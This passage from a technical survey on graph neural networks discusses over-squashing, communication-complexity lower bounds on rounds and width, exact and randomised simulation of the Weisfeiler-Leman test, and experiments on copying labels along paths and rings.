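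The separation is useful, but neither definition is precise enough to settle every case. Whether a grid has a topological bottleneck depends on the measure. Its inner edges have curvature 0, which suggests that it has none. Another common measure, the Cheeger constant, is the smallest number of edges one must cut to split off part of the graph, per node in the smaller part. Cutting an m × m grid in half removes m edges and leaves m²/2 nodes on each side, so the constant is at most 2/m and approaches 0 as the grid grows. (Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica also state that the effective resistance between opposite corners grows linearly with the size of the grid. It grows only logarithmically, because the current can spread over many routes.)

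Counting messages also overstates how much information a node's state must hold. Defined this way, the computational bottleneck of a node in the middle of a long path is 39,366 after ten rounds, although only 21 nodes, including itself, are within ten edges of it. A state with six possible values is enough to compute prefix sums on the same path.

The two problems often occur together, which is a reason to keep the shared name. In the graph with one bridge, larger groups weaken influence across the bridge and also increase the number of labels that may have to cross it. A designer who sees poor results on such a graph may not know which problem is responsible.

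Mishayev and colleagues separate them with a task called Two-Radius. It has n sources, n targets and one central node, which is joined to all of them. Each source has a key and a label, and each target must output the label of the source with the same key. Everything is two steps apart, but all the labels have to pass through the central node. The counting argument applies as before, with n! arrangements, and Mishayev and colleagues show that the widths of the central node's states, added up over all rounds, must be at least

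$$\frac{n}{2b}\log_2\frac{n}{2}$$

Extra central nodes don't help a network that sends the same message to all neighbours, because each central node then receives the same total. With one central node, the effective resistance between a source and a target is 2 for every n, the Cheeger constant is 1 and the curvature is 0, so none of these measures changes as the task gets harder. In the experiments, a GCN's accuracy fell as n grew, but its gradients shrank only slightly.

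The derivative bound does shrink as n grows, but much more slowly than the exponential decline over long distances. For a network that averages, the entry of $\tilde A^2$ for a source and a target is 1/(4n + 2), which falls from 1/42 for n = 10 to 1/802 for n = 200.

The counting bound also doesn't explain why the networks failed. The experiments used only ten different labels, so 200 of them take 664 bits, or 21 32-bit numbers, and each state had 256 or 1,024 numbers. Mishayev and colleagues acknowledge that state width is not the only difficulty. They suspect the main one is combining a growing collection of labels in one state while keeping them distinguishable. Message passing can come close to solving the task, since GAT with wide states reached about 90% for n = 200. A transformer, which connects all nodes directly, got 100%.

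### Does it matter in practice?

Kormann and colleagues doubt that over-squashing limits networks much on real data. They argue that the relevant labels are usually nearby, and that a bottleneck edge often separates groups that have little to do with each other's labels. They also expect that most tasks don't depend on the exact combination of all the labels in a node's ball, so that a fixed-size state can summarise them.

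They changed the edges of the graphs with three methods designed to reduce over-squashing, and the results didn't improve consistently. The best accuracy of a GIN rose from 66.5% to 72.9% on a dataset of proteins but fell from 60.6% to 58.4% on a dataset of enzymes. They also tested on ten datasets whether less negative curvature was associated with higher accuracy. No dataset showed a significantly positive link for both of the curvature measures they used.

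These results show that the three methods are unreliable, but they are weaker evidence about over-squashing. On a dataset where nearby labels are enough, relieving a bottleneck cannot help much, whether or not it would help on other data. And because curvature doesn't change in Two-Radius as n grows, a test based on curvature could miss a shortage of capacity.

Alon and Yahav's experiments with molecules are the best evidence on the other side. They took networks that others had already tuned to predict chemical properties and, in the last round, let every atom receive messages from every other. The average error fell by 42%. Under-reaching can't explain most of this, because most of the networks already had enough rounds to carry a message across at least 90% of the molecules, and networks with ten rounds did no better than the originals. Doubling the width of one type of network reduced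 its error by only 5.5%.

However, this doesn't show that the original states were too small, because in a network that adds up its messages, the new last round still combines all the atoms' states into one list of the same width. The gain may instead come from shorter routes and stronger influence, or from giving each atom a summary of the whole molecule.

Alon and Yahav also tested networks on choosing the right variable for a given place in a computer program, a task they compare to NeighborsMatch. The same change to the last round helped much less on this task. The best accuracy rose from 88.3% to 88.4% on programs from projects in the training data, and from 82.9% to 83.8% on programs from new projects.

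## Graphs of small diameter that still need many rounds

An edge with low capacity limits how much a network can send across it in one round, but the network can split a long message over many rounds. The number of rounds then depends on how much information must cross the edge, and it can be far larger than the diameter.

Consider a graph made of two stars, each with a centre and 3,200 numbered leaves, with an edge joining the two centres. Every leaf holds a bit, and the network must decide whether the two stars hold the same bits in the same order. The diameter is 3, so a few rounds are enough if messages can be any size. If each message is a single 32-bit number, sending one star's 3,200 bits across the middle edge takes 100 rounds.

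In general, about D rounds are enough to collect the whole graph when message size is unlimited, but it may take a number of rounds proportional to n when messages are limited to about log n bits (*Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Degeneracy and k-Core*, 2026).

Communication complexity, a theory that Andrew Yao introduced in 1979, can show that every method must send all the bits.

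### Two players with one string each

Alice and Bob each receive a string of k bits and want to compute something that depends on both strings. They agree on a method beforehand, and they can calculate as much as they like for free. The only cost is the number of bits they exchange. Two problems matter here:

- **Equality:** are the two strings the same?
- **Disjointness:** each string describes a set, with a 1 in position i if the set contains i. Do the two sets have no element in common?

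For Equality, Alice can send her whole string, which takes k bits, and no exact method can use fewer. Suppose the players exchange only k − 1 bits. There are $2^{k-1}$ possible conversations but $2^k$ strings, so for some two different strings x and x′, the players have the same conversation when both hold x as when both hold x′. If Alice holds x and Bob holds x′, each sees exactly what they would see if the other held the same string as they do, so the conversation is the same again and they wrongly answer "equal".

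The argument also works for Disjointness if Bob's set contains exactly the elements missing from Alice's. All $2^k$ such pairs are disjoint. If two of them produced the same conversation, the players would still answer "disjoint" after swapping Bob's sets between the two pairs, even though the sets overlap in at least one of the swapped pairs.

The two problems differ once the players may make occasional errors. For Equality, they can use shared random bits to pick a random set of positions. Alice tells Bob whether her string has an odd or even number of ones there, and Bob compares this with his own string. If the strings differ, this test detects it half the time. After 20 tests, the chance of missing a difference is below one in a million, whatever the length of the strings. For Disjointness, the players must exchange a number of bits proportional to k, even with randomness and a small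 constant chance of error.

### From a conversation to a number of rounds

To apply this to a network, divide the graph's nodes between the players. Alice calculates the states of all the nodes on her side, and Bob does the same on his. Each needs the other's help only for messages that cross between the two sides. If c edges cross, and a message consists of w numbers with p bits each, then L rounds carry at most 2cwpL bits, counting both directions. If the problem requires the players to exchange K bits, then

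$$L \ge \frac{K}{2\,c\,w\,p}$$

For the two stars, K = 3,200, c = 1 and wp = 32, so every exact method needs at least 50 rounds. The diameter doesn't appear in the formula. This bound adds up everything that crosses the cut over all the rounds, whereas the counting bound for looking up a leaf concerned how much the root's state could hold.

The players can do whatever the network's nodes can do, so the bound holds for any update functions and for nodes with identifiers.

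### Long paths joined by a shallow tree

A single edge between two halves of a graph is an obvious bottleneck. Das Sarma, Holzer and colleagues (2010), in *Distributed Verification and Hardness of Distributed Approximation*, use graphs in which hundreds of thousands of separate paths may connect the two ends. They build on earlier constructions by Peleg and Rubinovich and by Elkin:

1. Take k parallel paths with m nodes each, and line them up so that the nodes form m columns.
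2. Add a binary tree with m leaves, one for each column.
3. Join each leaf to all k nodes in its column.

A message can travel between any two nodes by going up the tree and down again, so the diameter is only $2\log_2 m + 2$.

The task is to check a subgraph. Some of the edges carry a mark, and the network must decide whether the marked edges connect all the nodes. Das Sarma and colleagues encode Disjointness in the marks. Alice controls the first leaf of the tree and Bob controls the last. All edges of the paths and the tree have marks. Alice marks the edge from her leaf to path i if her bit i is 0, Bob does the same at his end, and the other edges between leaves and paths have no mark. With three paths, for example:

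| Path | Alice's bit | Bob's bit | Joined to the tree at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Alice's end |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Bob's end |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | neither end |

Path 3 is cut off because both sets contain 3. The marked edges therefore connect everything exactly when the sets are disjoint.

Das Sarma and colleagues move the cut between Alice and Bob every round, because a fixed cut down the middle crosses all k paths and gives only a weak bound. At the start, Alice knows the state of every node except Bob's leaf, because nothing else depends on Bob's string. After each round she gives up one more column at Bob's end. For each path node in the columns she keeps, she already knows the previous states of all its neighbours, so she can calculate its new state without Bob's help.

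Alice needs help only with the tree. Some tree nodes have descendants both in the columns she keeps and in those she has given up. At most one such node matters on each level, and it has two children, so Bob has to send her at most $2\log_2 m$ messages per round. Alice does the same for Bob, who gives up columns at her end. This works for about m/2 rounds, until they no longer share any columns.

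A network that finishes sooner therefore gives the players a way to solve Disjointness with at most $4wp\log_2 m$ bits per round. Up to constant factors, the number of rounds is at least

$$\min\left(m,\ \frac{k}{wp\,\log m}\right)$$

The tree is short but can carry too little information per round, so most of the information would have to travel along the paths, which are too long to deliver it quickly. With messages of about log n bits, choosing both m and k close to √n gives a lower bound of √n rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

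The constants are large enough to matter. With 1,024 columns, 655,000 paths and 32-bit messages, the graph has about 671 million nodes and a diameter of 22. In 511 rounds the players would exchange at most 654,080 bits, which is too few for an exact answer. The check therefore needs more than 500 rounds, which is many times the diameter but far below √n, about 25,900.

Das Sarma and colleagues also give bounds for other diameters, where B is the number of bits per message:

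| Diameter | Rounds needed, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 3 | $(n/B)^{1/4}$ |
| 4 | $(n/B)^{1/3}$ |
| about log n | $\sqrt{n/(B\log n)}$ |
| $n^\delta$, with δ between 0 and ½ | $\sqrt{n/B}$ |

With messages of about log n bits, algorithms can do almost all of the checks studied in on the order of $\sqrt{n}\,\log^* n + D$ rounds, so the lower bounds are close to the best possible. The bounds also imply that checking a structure can take more rounds than building one. A network can build a spanning tree, a tree of edges that reaches every node, in O(D) rounds with one-bit messages, but checking exactly whether a given set of edges is a spanning tree takes about √n rounds on some graphs of small diameter.

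The same graphs show why finding shortest paths can take so many rounds when edges have lengths. We can change the marks so that marked edges connect Alice's leaf to Bob's exactly when their sets overlap. If every marked edge has length 1 and every other edge is longer than αn, the distance between the two leaves is below n when the sets overlap and above αn when they don't. Any method that finds the distance to within a factor of α can tell these cases apart, so it needs as many rounds as the check, even if α is a million.

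*Girth Approximations in the CONGEST Model* (2026) uses this technique, through a lemma by Das Sarma and colleagues, to show that estimating the length of the shortest directed cycle to within a factor below 3 takes $n^{3/5}$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

### Loukas's bounds on depth and width

The results above concern networks of processors in the CONGEST model. Loukas proves that they carry over to graph neural networks. If no CONGEST algorithm with b-bit messages solves a problem in fewer than L rounds, then no message-passing network with fewer than L rounds solves it either, provided that its width is at most

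$$w \le \frac{b - \log_2 n}{p}$$

The proof extends the equivalence with LOCAL by tracking message size. A node can send its whole state and its identifier, and the receiver can compute the network's message from them. In a graph of n nodes whose states each hold w numbers of p bits, this takes wp + log₂ n bits. For a million nodes and states of 64 numbers with 20 bits each, that is about 1,300 bits, so a lower bound on rounds for 1,300-bit messages also applies to the network.

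Loukas uses this to translate a series of known results. He assumes that each number has about log n bits, enough to hold an identifier. The bounds below leave out constant factors:

| Task | Bound on rounds L and width w | Rounds at constant width |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a ring of a given even length, 4 or more | $Lw \ge \sqrt n/\log n$ | $\sqrt n/\log n$ |
| Detect a ring of a given odd length, 5 or more | $Lw \ge n/\log n$ | $n/\log n$ |
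| Check whether a marked subgraph is connected | $L\sqrt w \ge \sqrt n/\log n$ | $\sqrt n/\log n$ |
| Approximate a shortest path | $L\sqrt w \ge \sqrt n/\log n$ | $\sqrt n/\log n$ |
| Compute the diameter | $Lw \ge n/\log n$ | $n/\log n$ |
| Find a largest independent set | stated for constant width only | $n^2/\log^2 n$ |

An independent set is a set of nodes with no edges between them. The lower bound on rounds for the independent set problem is almost as high as possible, because a graph has fewer than n²/2 edges and sending them all one at a time takes about that many rounds. The bound holds even if every node can do unlimited computation in each round.

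Detecting a short ring can take many rounds, which is surprising because the task is local. A node in a ring of six is at most three steps from the rest of the ring, so three rounds are enough if nodes have identifiers and message size is unlimited. With short messages, a node may have too many possible rings to check in three rounds.

The proof again uses Disjointness. Alice gets two rows of k nodes, Bob gets a copy of both rows, and an edge joins each node to its copy, which takes 2k edges. Each player's string has k² bits, one for each pair of a node from the first row and a node from the second. For every bit that is 1, the player connects that pair by a path of two edges. If both players have a 1 for the same pair, their two paths and two of the joining edges form a ring of six. There are no other rings of six, since a ring on one player's side has at least eight edges. So k² bits have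 to cross 2k edges, which takes a number of rounds proportional to k/(wp). The graph has up to about 2k² nodes, so k is proportional to √n.

For the diameter, Loukas describes a construction by Abboud and colleagues in which each string's length is proportional to n, but only about log n edges join the two sides. The players can tell whether their sets are disjoint from whether the diameter is at least five. A network needs about $n/(w\log^2 n)$ rounds to determine whether it is, although any two nodes are only a few steps apart.

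All these are worst-case bounds for networks without a readout. They describe how the requirements grow with graph size, but because of the hidden constants, a designer can't use them to calculate the depth needed for graphs of, say, 50 nodes.

### Testing the bounds on rings of four

Loukas tested whether trained networks follow this pattern when detecting a ring of four nodes, the task he used to compare starting labels. He used graphs with 8, 16, 24, 32 and 44 nodes, whose average diameters ranged from 4 to 11, with 1,000 training graphs and 200 test graphs for each size. The networks were GINs with consistent identifiers, widths of 2, 10 or 20, and 5, 10, 15 or 20 rounds. He trained four networks for each combination of graph size, width and number of rounds, 240 in all.

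Even small networks classified every test graph correctly when the graphs had 8 or 16 nodes. On larger graphs, no network exceeded 95% accuracy, and at the largest size the best network scored below 80%. Among networks with the same product of depth and width, accuracy fell as the graphs grew.

For each graph size, Loukas also looked for the smallest product of depth and width at which some network exceeded 95% accuracy. Almost every network at or above this threshold also solved the task, whether it was deep and narrow or shallow and wide. This suggests that depth and width can replace each other here, which the theory doesn't guarantee. But no network exceeded 95% on graphs with more than 16 nodes, so the evidence for the threshold can come only from the two smallest sizes.

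He warns that such an experiment cannot confirm a lower bound, because training may miss the best result that any network of a given size could achieve. The experiment could have refuted the theory, but only if a network below the bound had solved all the hard cases.

A calculation shows that his warning applies here. Two rounds are enough to find rings of four if each node's state has a slot for every node. In the first round, each node collects a list of its neighbours. In the second, it adds up its neighbours' lists, which gives the number of neighbours it shares with every other node. If it shares two or more with any of them, there is a ring of four. For 44 nodes, each count is below 64, so four counts fit into one 32-bit floating-point number without rounding. Eleven numbers hold all the counts, and a twelfth holds the node's identifier. The widest networks had 20 numbers per node and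 up to 20 rounds, so their failure on 44 nodes must come from the training or from the limits of their update functions.

The amount of training data may be part of the explanation. Vignac, Loukas and Frossard (2020), in *Building powerful and equivariant graph neural networks with structural message-passing*, trained GINs with random identifiers to detect rings of six in graphs of 56 nodes. Accuracy was 81% with 1,000 training graphs and 96% with 5,000. They also tested a network whose state at each node is a matrix with one row for every node in the graph. On rings of four, this network got 100% at every size from 12 to 36 nodes, while the GIN with random identifiers fell from 99% to 88%. The larger state may have helped, and so may the network's design, which gives the same output however the nodes are numbered, a property that a GIN with random identifiers has to learn from examples.

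A later experiment gives stronger evidence that the amount of communication matters. In *How hard is to distinguish graphs with graph neural networks?*, Loukas (2020) joined two random connected graphs of equal size by a single edge and trained networks to identify the combined graph regardless of how its nodes were numbered. He proves that the number of symbols crossing the edge must grow in proportion to n², both on average and in the worst case. When both halves are trees, it must grow in proportion to n.

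Loukas trained 420 networks on 12 such tasks, four with general graphs and eight with trees. For general graphs with 6, 8, 10 and 12 nodes, the communication capacity needed for 99% accuracy was 4, 8, 24 and 112. Networks with too little capacity also failed on their training graphs, so the problem wasn't generalisation. The predicted minimum was close to the measured one, but only because he counted each number in a state as a single bit. At 32 bits per number, the predicted minimum would have been 32 times lower.

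### One exact step of the Weisfeiler-Leman test

A step of the Weisfeiler-Leman test looks like an ideal task for message passing, because a node can receive all the colours it needs in one round. In the November 2026 version of their paper, however, Cui and colleagues prove that a network whose weights are fixed in advance may need

$$L = \Omega\!\left(D + \frac{m}{wp}\right)$$

rounds for a single exact step, where m is now the number of edges. The graphs in the proof can have a diameter as small as 8 and a number of edges proportional to n². With 32-bit messages, the number of rounds then grows in proportion to n².

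The difficulty is naming the new colours. After one round, a node has its own colour and the multiset of its neighbours' colours, and it must map this pair to one of C colour names. With 100 colours, a node with ten neighbours can have about 4 × 10¹⁵ different pairs, so any fixed rule gives many different pairs the same name. A graph of 100 nodes contains at most 100 different pairs, so there are enough names for those that occur. But to assign the names without a clash, the network must determine which pairs occur elsewhere in the graph. Cui and colleagues call this a hidden global relabelling problem.

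A node could avoid clashes by using a full description of its pair as the new name, but these descriptions grow with every step, and the node has to send them to its neighbours. The theorem therefore assumes that a name is much shorter than m bits.

The proof uses Equality. Alice and Bob each arrange about m bits in a square grid and build a graph from them. Each graph has one node for each row and two for each column, one for 0 and one for 1. Each row node is joined to the 0-node or the 1-node of every column, depending on the bit in that position. Each graph also has a hub joined to all its row and column nodes, and a path connects the two hubs.

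Extra nodes give every row and column node its own number of neighbours, with the same numbers on both sides. The test then proceeds as follows:

1. After one step, each row and column node on a player's side has a colour of its own.
2. After two steps, the colour of a row node also reflects the bits in its row.
3. After three steps, the colour of the hub reflects all the bits.

The two hubs have the same colour after three steps exactly when the strings are equal. If a network can perform each step in L rounds, the players can run it three times and then compare the names of the hubs' colours. Only one edge has to cross between the players, so they exchange at most about 6wpL bits plus one colour name. Testing equality requires about m bits, which gives the second term of the bound. The first term comes from the distance between the hubs.

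Cui and colleagues also show how to do the relabelling in a stronger model, where one node is marked as the root and nodes can tell their edges apart. The network builds a spanning tree, collects the pairs at the root, removes duplicates, sorts the rest and uses each pair's place in the order as its new colour. The root then sends the list back to every node. This takes $O(D + m\log C/(wp))$ rounds, close to the lower bound. They don't know whether anonymous networks can do as well without a marked root and distinguishable edges.

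### Allowing a small chance of error

Randomness reduces the communication needed for a step of the test, just as it does for Equality. Each node applies the same random hash function to its pair and takes the result as its new colour. Equal pairs always get the same colour. Two different pairs may collide, with a probability of roughly 1/C if there are C colours. A graph with n nodes has at most about n²/2 ways to choose two different pairs, so a collision anywhere in the graph is unlikely when C is much larger than n².

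Cui and colleagues prove that $3n^2/(2\varepsilon)$ colours are enough to keep the chance of any collision below ε. With that many colours, one round is enough. For 1,000 nodes and a 1% chance of failure, this means 150 million colours, or 28 bits per message. 38 bits are enough to keep the chance of failure at 1% over 999 steps.

*Exponentially Improving the Complexity of Simulating the Weisfeiler-Lehman Test* (Aamand, Chen and colleagues, 2022) had already shown that ordinary ReLU networks can do this. Every colour gets a random bit, each node sends its colour's bit, and the receiver adds up the bits. If one node has two red neighbours and one blue, and another has one red and two blue, their sums differ whenever red and blue have different bits, which has probability 1/2. Repeating this with new random bits makes it as unlikely as desired that different neighbourhoods give the same sums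 every time. The messages need only about log n bits, and the number of weights grows only as a power of log n. Earlier constructions needed messages of about n bits. One of them could also need exponentially many weights, and another needed weights chosen for the particular graph.

The cost of a step therefore depends on what "matching the test" means:

| Requirement | Rounds for one step |
|---|---|
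| Weights chosen for one known graph | 1, with about log n bits per message |
| Fixed weights, exact on every graph | at least D + m/(wp), up to a constant factor |
| Random weights, small chance of error, at least $3n^2/(2\varepsilon)$ colours | 1, with about log C bits per message |
| Random weights, small chance of error, only about n colours | at least D + min(log\* n, n/(wp)), up to a constant factor |

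Message-passing networks are as powerful as the Weisfeiler-Leman test if their weights may depend on the graph, but Cui and colleagues show that finding such weights can itself take many rounds of communication. If the same weights have to work exactly for all graphs, no fixed depth and message size is enough. The usual claim that these networks match the test is made without separating the two cases.

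The random version is the most relevant in practice, and it largely supports the claim. A 1% chance of error is small compared with the errors that trained networks already make. But the guarantee applies to each graph separately, with weights drawn at random after the graph is chosen. If the weights are drawn once and reused, the network is an ordinary fixed network, and the lower bound implies that it fails on some graphs. Such graphs may be rare, because the proof uses specially built ones. Cui and colleagues leave open how much an exact step requires on typical or real-world graphs.

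## Copying a label along a path: information within reach but not used

In a copying task, one node must output a label that another node holds, and marks on the two nodes show which label to copy and where. Only one small label is sent, so message size and bottlenecks are not the difficulty. Trained networks still often fail, even when they run many more rounds than the label needs to arrive.

Bodnar and colleagues introduced the RingTransfer task in 2021. In a ring of 2d nodes, a marked source holds one of five labels, and the node opposite, d steps away, must output that label. *Reachability Is Not Enough* (Bianchi, 2026) adds a version on a path, called Marked PathCopy. The path contains a marked source, a marked query node that must output the source's label, three labeled distractors, and 3 to 10 other nodes. The distractors prevent a network from succeeding by copying whichever label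 arrives.

A procedure like breadth-first search solves both tasks in d rounds by spreading the label outwards from the source, one step per round. Each node needs to store only its marks and either a blank or one of the five labels. With fewer than d rounds, the label cannot reach the query node, and the answer there is right 20% of the time, the same as guessing.

*Hierarchical Pooling for Sheaf Neural Networks* (2026) tested a network on a ring of 24 nodes, where d = 12. With 3 or 6 rounds, the network scored 20% in every run because the label was out of reach. With 12 rounds, it averaged 72%, with a standard deviation of 35 points between runs. Five runs scoring 100, 100, 100, 40 and 20, for example, would give these figures. The label was within reach in every 12-round run, so the low scores among them are failures of learning.

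### Trained up to 10 steps, tested up to 40

Bianchi trained nine kinds of graph neural network, each with about 100,000 weights, on 5,000 paths where the source and query were 2 to 10 steps apart. The test set had 500 new paths for each distance. Six of the networks can carry information at most 20 steps. The other three have no such limit because GraphGPS and GRIT connect all pairs of nodes directly, and the Tikhonov network solves a system of equations that covers the whole graph.

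Eight of the nine learned the task, with at least 99.6% accuracy on new paths at every distance from 2 to 10. The ninth, SONAR, never did better than guessing. The table gives the accuracy of the other eight at longer distances, averaged over five runs.

| Network | Reach | 11 steps | 12 | 15 | 20 | 21 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatedGCN | 20 | 55% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| AMP | 20 | 43% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
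| A-DGN | 20 | 93% | 38% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| MP-SSM | 20 | 97% | 59% | 20% | 21% | 21% | 19% |
| Stable-ChebNet | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| Tikhonov | whole graph | 100% | 100% | 98% | 30% | 24% | 20% |
| GraphGPS | whole graph | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GRIT | whole graph | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Stable-ChebNet's drop from 95% at 20 steps to 20% at 21 is under-reaching, and no training could prevent it. The same limit applies to the four networks above it in the table, but they failed on much shorter paths. GatedGCN was already no better than chance at 12 steps, although the label needed only 12 of the 20 rounds to arrive.

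These earlier failures are failures of learning. The training data included no distance above 10, and many rules fit the shorter distances equally well. For instance, a network that copies the label only if it arrives within ten rounds would get every training path right. The failures also don't depend on one choice of training settings. GatedGCN, AMP and A-DGN again scored about 20% at 15 and 20 steps when Bianchi trained them with a second configuration.

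Networks can do better when they train on longer distances, as did the one Sverdlov trained to copy labels over 15 steps. *Information propagation dynamics in Deep Graph Networks* (2024) also reports that A-DGN kept errors low at distances of 10 and more, where ordinary networks got worse.

That second result is weaker evidence than it seems. As *Port-Hamiltonian Architectural Bias for Long-Range Propagation in Deep Graph Networks* (2024) describes the task, the source always holds 1 and the target always holds 0. The network must swap these two values and preserve those of all other nodes, which are random numbers between 0 and 0.5. The correct output at the target is therefore always 1, so a network could get it right without any messages by outputting 1 wherever the label is almost exactly 0.

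### Changing the label and moving the query

A network that scores 20% may be ignoring the source, copying a distractor, or failing because the path is longer than those in training. To find out which, Bianchi changed the inputs to trained networks.

One test replaced the source's label with each of the other four. At 15 steps, this never changed the answers of GatedGCN or AMP, and it changed A-DGN's answer in 0.01% of cases and MP-SSM's in 2.5%, so the source had almost no effect on any of them. Changing the distractors' labels, however, changed MP-SSM's answer in 51% of cases.

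In another test, Bianchi moved the query's mark to a node 2 to 10 steps from the source and left the long path unchanged. All eight networks then copied the label correctly, which rules out the path's length as the cause. GraphGPS and GRIT followed the source's label and ignored the distractors at every distance tested.

### Influence profiles and R₉₀

Bianchi also measures the distance between a node and the labels that affect its output. As with over-squashing, the influence of node u on node v is a derivative, but of v's output score instead of its state. For labels that cannot vary continuously, it is the average change in the score when another valid label replaces u's. Dividing each influence by the total and adding up the shares at each distance gives v's influence profile. R₉₀ is the smallest radius that contains at least 90% of the influence.

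For example, suppose each node on a long path repeatedly averages its own state and its two neighbours' states. After four rounds, the nine labels within reach of a node have weights 1, 4, 10, 16, 19, 16, 10, 4 and 1, all divided by 81.

| Distance | Share of influence | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| 1 | 39.5% | 63.0% |
| 2 | 24.7% | 87.7% |
| 3 | 9.9% | 97.5% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 100% |

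The reach is 4, but R₉₀ is 3.

A larger R₉₀ is not always better. In one of Bianchi's tasks, every node must output a weighted average of all the inputs, with weights that fall slowly with distance. Stable-ChebNet had a smaller R₉₀ than GraphGPS (14 versus 48) but also a smaller error (0.023 versus 0.265, relative to the size of the correct outputs). The profile also combines all nodes at the same distance, so tests like changing the source's label are needed to show whether a network uses the right one.

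### Why averaging spreads so slowly

The gap between reach and R₉₀ grows with the number of rounds. After T rounds of averaging, a node's state is the expected label at the end of a random walk of T steps that starts at that node. Each step goes left, goes right or stays put with equal probability. Steps in opposite directions mostly cancel, so the walk rarely gets far. Each step adds 2/3 to the variance of the walk's position, which makes the typical distance from the start

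$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}T} \approx 0.8\sqrt{T}$$

Doubling the distance therefore takes four times as many rounds:

| Rounds (= reach) | R₉₀ |
|---|---|
| 25 | 7 |
| 100 | 13 |
| 400 | 27 |
| 1,600 | 54 |

Bianchi proves this square-root law for every method that combines such averages with non-negative weights, on any graph where random walks spread at this rate. The proof also covers methods that mix some of the original label back in at each round. In one example, each update gives the neighbours' states a weight of 0.995 and the original label a weight of 0.005. R₉₀ at the end of a 120-node path is then 7 after 20 rounds, 18 after 160 rounds, and 23 once the states stop changing. The weights are right, but the earlier values are lower because the calculation stops before distant labels have had their full effect.

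The law doesn't explain why GatedGCN fails at 12 steps, because a trained network isn't limited to averaging. The copying procedure, for example, moves a label one step per round without weakening it.

### Filters with negative weights

Repeated averaging can leave part of a node's original state at that node, and negative weights can cancel that part. On a long ring, let S replace each node's state with the average of its two neighbours' states. Applying S twice gives a weight of 1/4 to each node two steps away and 1/2 to the node itself. Doubling this result and subtracting the original state leaves a weight of 1/2 for each node two steps away and 0 for the node itself.

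Chebyshev polynomials continue this pattern:

$$T_0 = I, \quad T_1 = S, \quad T_{k+1} = 2S\,T_k - T_{k-1}$$

On a ring with more than 2k nodes, $T_k$ gives a weight of 1/2 to each of the two nodes exactly k steps away and 0 to all others. Raising the degree k by one takes one more round, so influence moves a full step per round, but no faster, because the reach limit still applies.

For the example with weights 0.995 and 0.005, Bianchi's formulas give 919 rounds of ordinary updates to guarantee an error of at most 1% on any path, compared with 46 for a Chebyshev filter.

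The same polynomials can be much harder to learn when written in another form. Bianchi trained one filter that combined the Chebyshev polynomials $T_0$ to $T_{20}$ and another that combined the plain powers $S^0$ to $S^{20}$. Both filters can represent the same functions and have the same number of weights. Both were almost perfect at 10 steps, the longest distance in training, but at 15 steps the Chebyshev filter scored 100% and the other 19%. This is probably due in part to the size of the coefficients. To select the nodes 20 steps away, the Chebyshev filter needs a single coefficient of 1, while the plain powers need coefficients with alternating signs, the largest about 6.6 million.

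Chebyshev filters for graphs date from 2016, and the more popular GCN is a simplified version with degree 1. *Return of ChebNet* (Hariri, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that the original design solved RingTransfer on rings of up to 50 nodes, where the label travels 25 steps, much farther than a GCN could carry it.

### Training through many rounds

Greater depth also makes a network harder to train. Adjusting the weights in an early round requires calculating how a small change in them affects the final error. This calculation multiplies one matrix of derivatives for each later round. If each matrix shrinks the result to 80% of its size, only about 1% is left after 20 rounds, and the early weights hardly change. This is the vanishing-gradient problem, already known from recurrent networks for text and other sequences.

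Arroyo, Gravina and colleagues (2025), in *On Vanishing Gradients, Over-Smoothing, and Over-Squashing in GNNs*, show that averaging over neighbours makes it worse. For a GCN layer without its nonlinearity, the squares of the factors by which the derivative matrix stretches or shrinks its input are

$$\lambda_i^2\,\mu_j$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the averaging matrix and the $\mu_j$ depend on the layer's weights. No $\lambda_i$ is larger than 1 in size, so averaging can only add to the shrinking.

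Larger weights don't solve this, because different patterns shrink at different rates. On a ring where each node takes the average of its two neighbours, a wave that repeats every six nodes halves in each round, while a pattern with the same value everywhere doesn't shrink. Doubling the weights would preserve the wave but make the constant pattern about a million times larger after 20 rounds.

The same shrinking can also cause over-smoothing, in which all nodes' states become more alike as rounds are added. Arroyo and colleagues prove that if every layer shrinks its input by at least some fixed percentage and turns zeros into zeros, all states approach 0, and so do the differences between neighbours. They offer this as a simpler explanation than the usual one, in which the states converge to a common pattern. Which explanation applies depends on the weights. For example, if the nodes of a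 six-node ring start with the values 6, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and each node repeatedly averages its value with its neighbours' values, every state approaches 1 rather than 0. *Stability-Shaped Deep Graph Learning* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2026) treats over-smoothing more generally as synchronisation, and counters it either by making the synchronised state unstable or by keeping the network close to the point where it would become unstable.

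Arroyo and colleagues' remedy is to carry each node's old state forward almost unchanged and add a small contribution from its neighbours in each round. They tested this on RingTransfer with a network in which nodes also receive messages directly from more distant nodes. When they made the old state fade faster without changing the connections, accuracy fell, so information was being lost even though the connections were still there.

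Researchers disagree about how far to strengthen the signal. In *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks*, Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues (2023) trained GCNs with exactly enough rounds for the label to reach its destination. Wider networks copied labels further, on rings and on two other kinds of graph. One of five labels takes very little space to store, so the extra width probably made training easier rather than providing needed capacity. Di Giovanni and colleagues warn that wider networks may generalise worse, but Arroyo and colleagues argue that strengthening the signal is essential because it can fade even on a well-connected graph. When the needed information is very far away, Kormann and colleagues recommend using transformers or adding edges instead of using enough rounds to cover the distance.

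Stable-ChebNet and A-DGN limit fading with antisymmetric weight matrices, which on their own rotate a state without shrinking or stretching it. Hariri and colleagues argue that Chebyshev filters need these matrices because the filters become unstable at high degrees, but their calculation replaces the Chebyshev polynomials with plain powers of a matrix whose eigenvalues can be as large as 2. Those powers grow exponentially, while Chebyshev polynomials stay between −1 and 1 on the range where the filter uses them. In Bianchi's weighted-average task, the stabilised and original versions had nearly the same error (0.023 and 0.024), though each network had only one such layer.

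A-DGN is designed to keep signals from fading quickly. On Marked PathCopy, it learned distances up to 10 almost perfectly but performed at chance at 15. Stable gradients help a network fit its training data, but they don't determine which rule it will follow at distances absent from that data.

### Rounding errors

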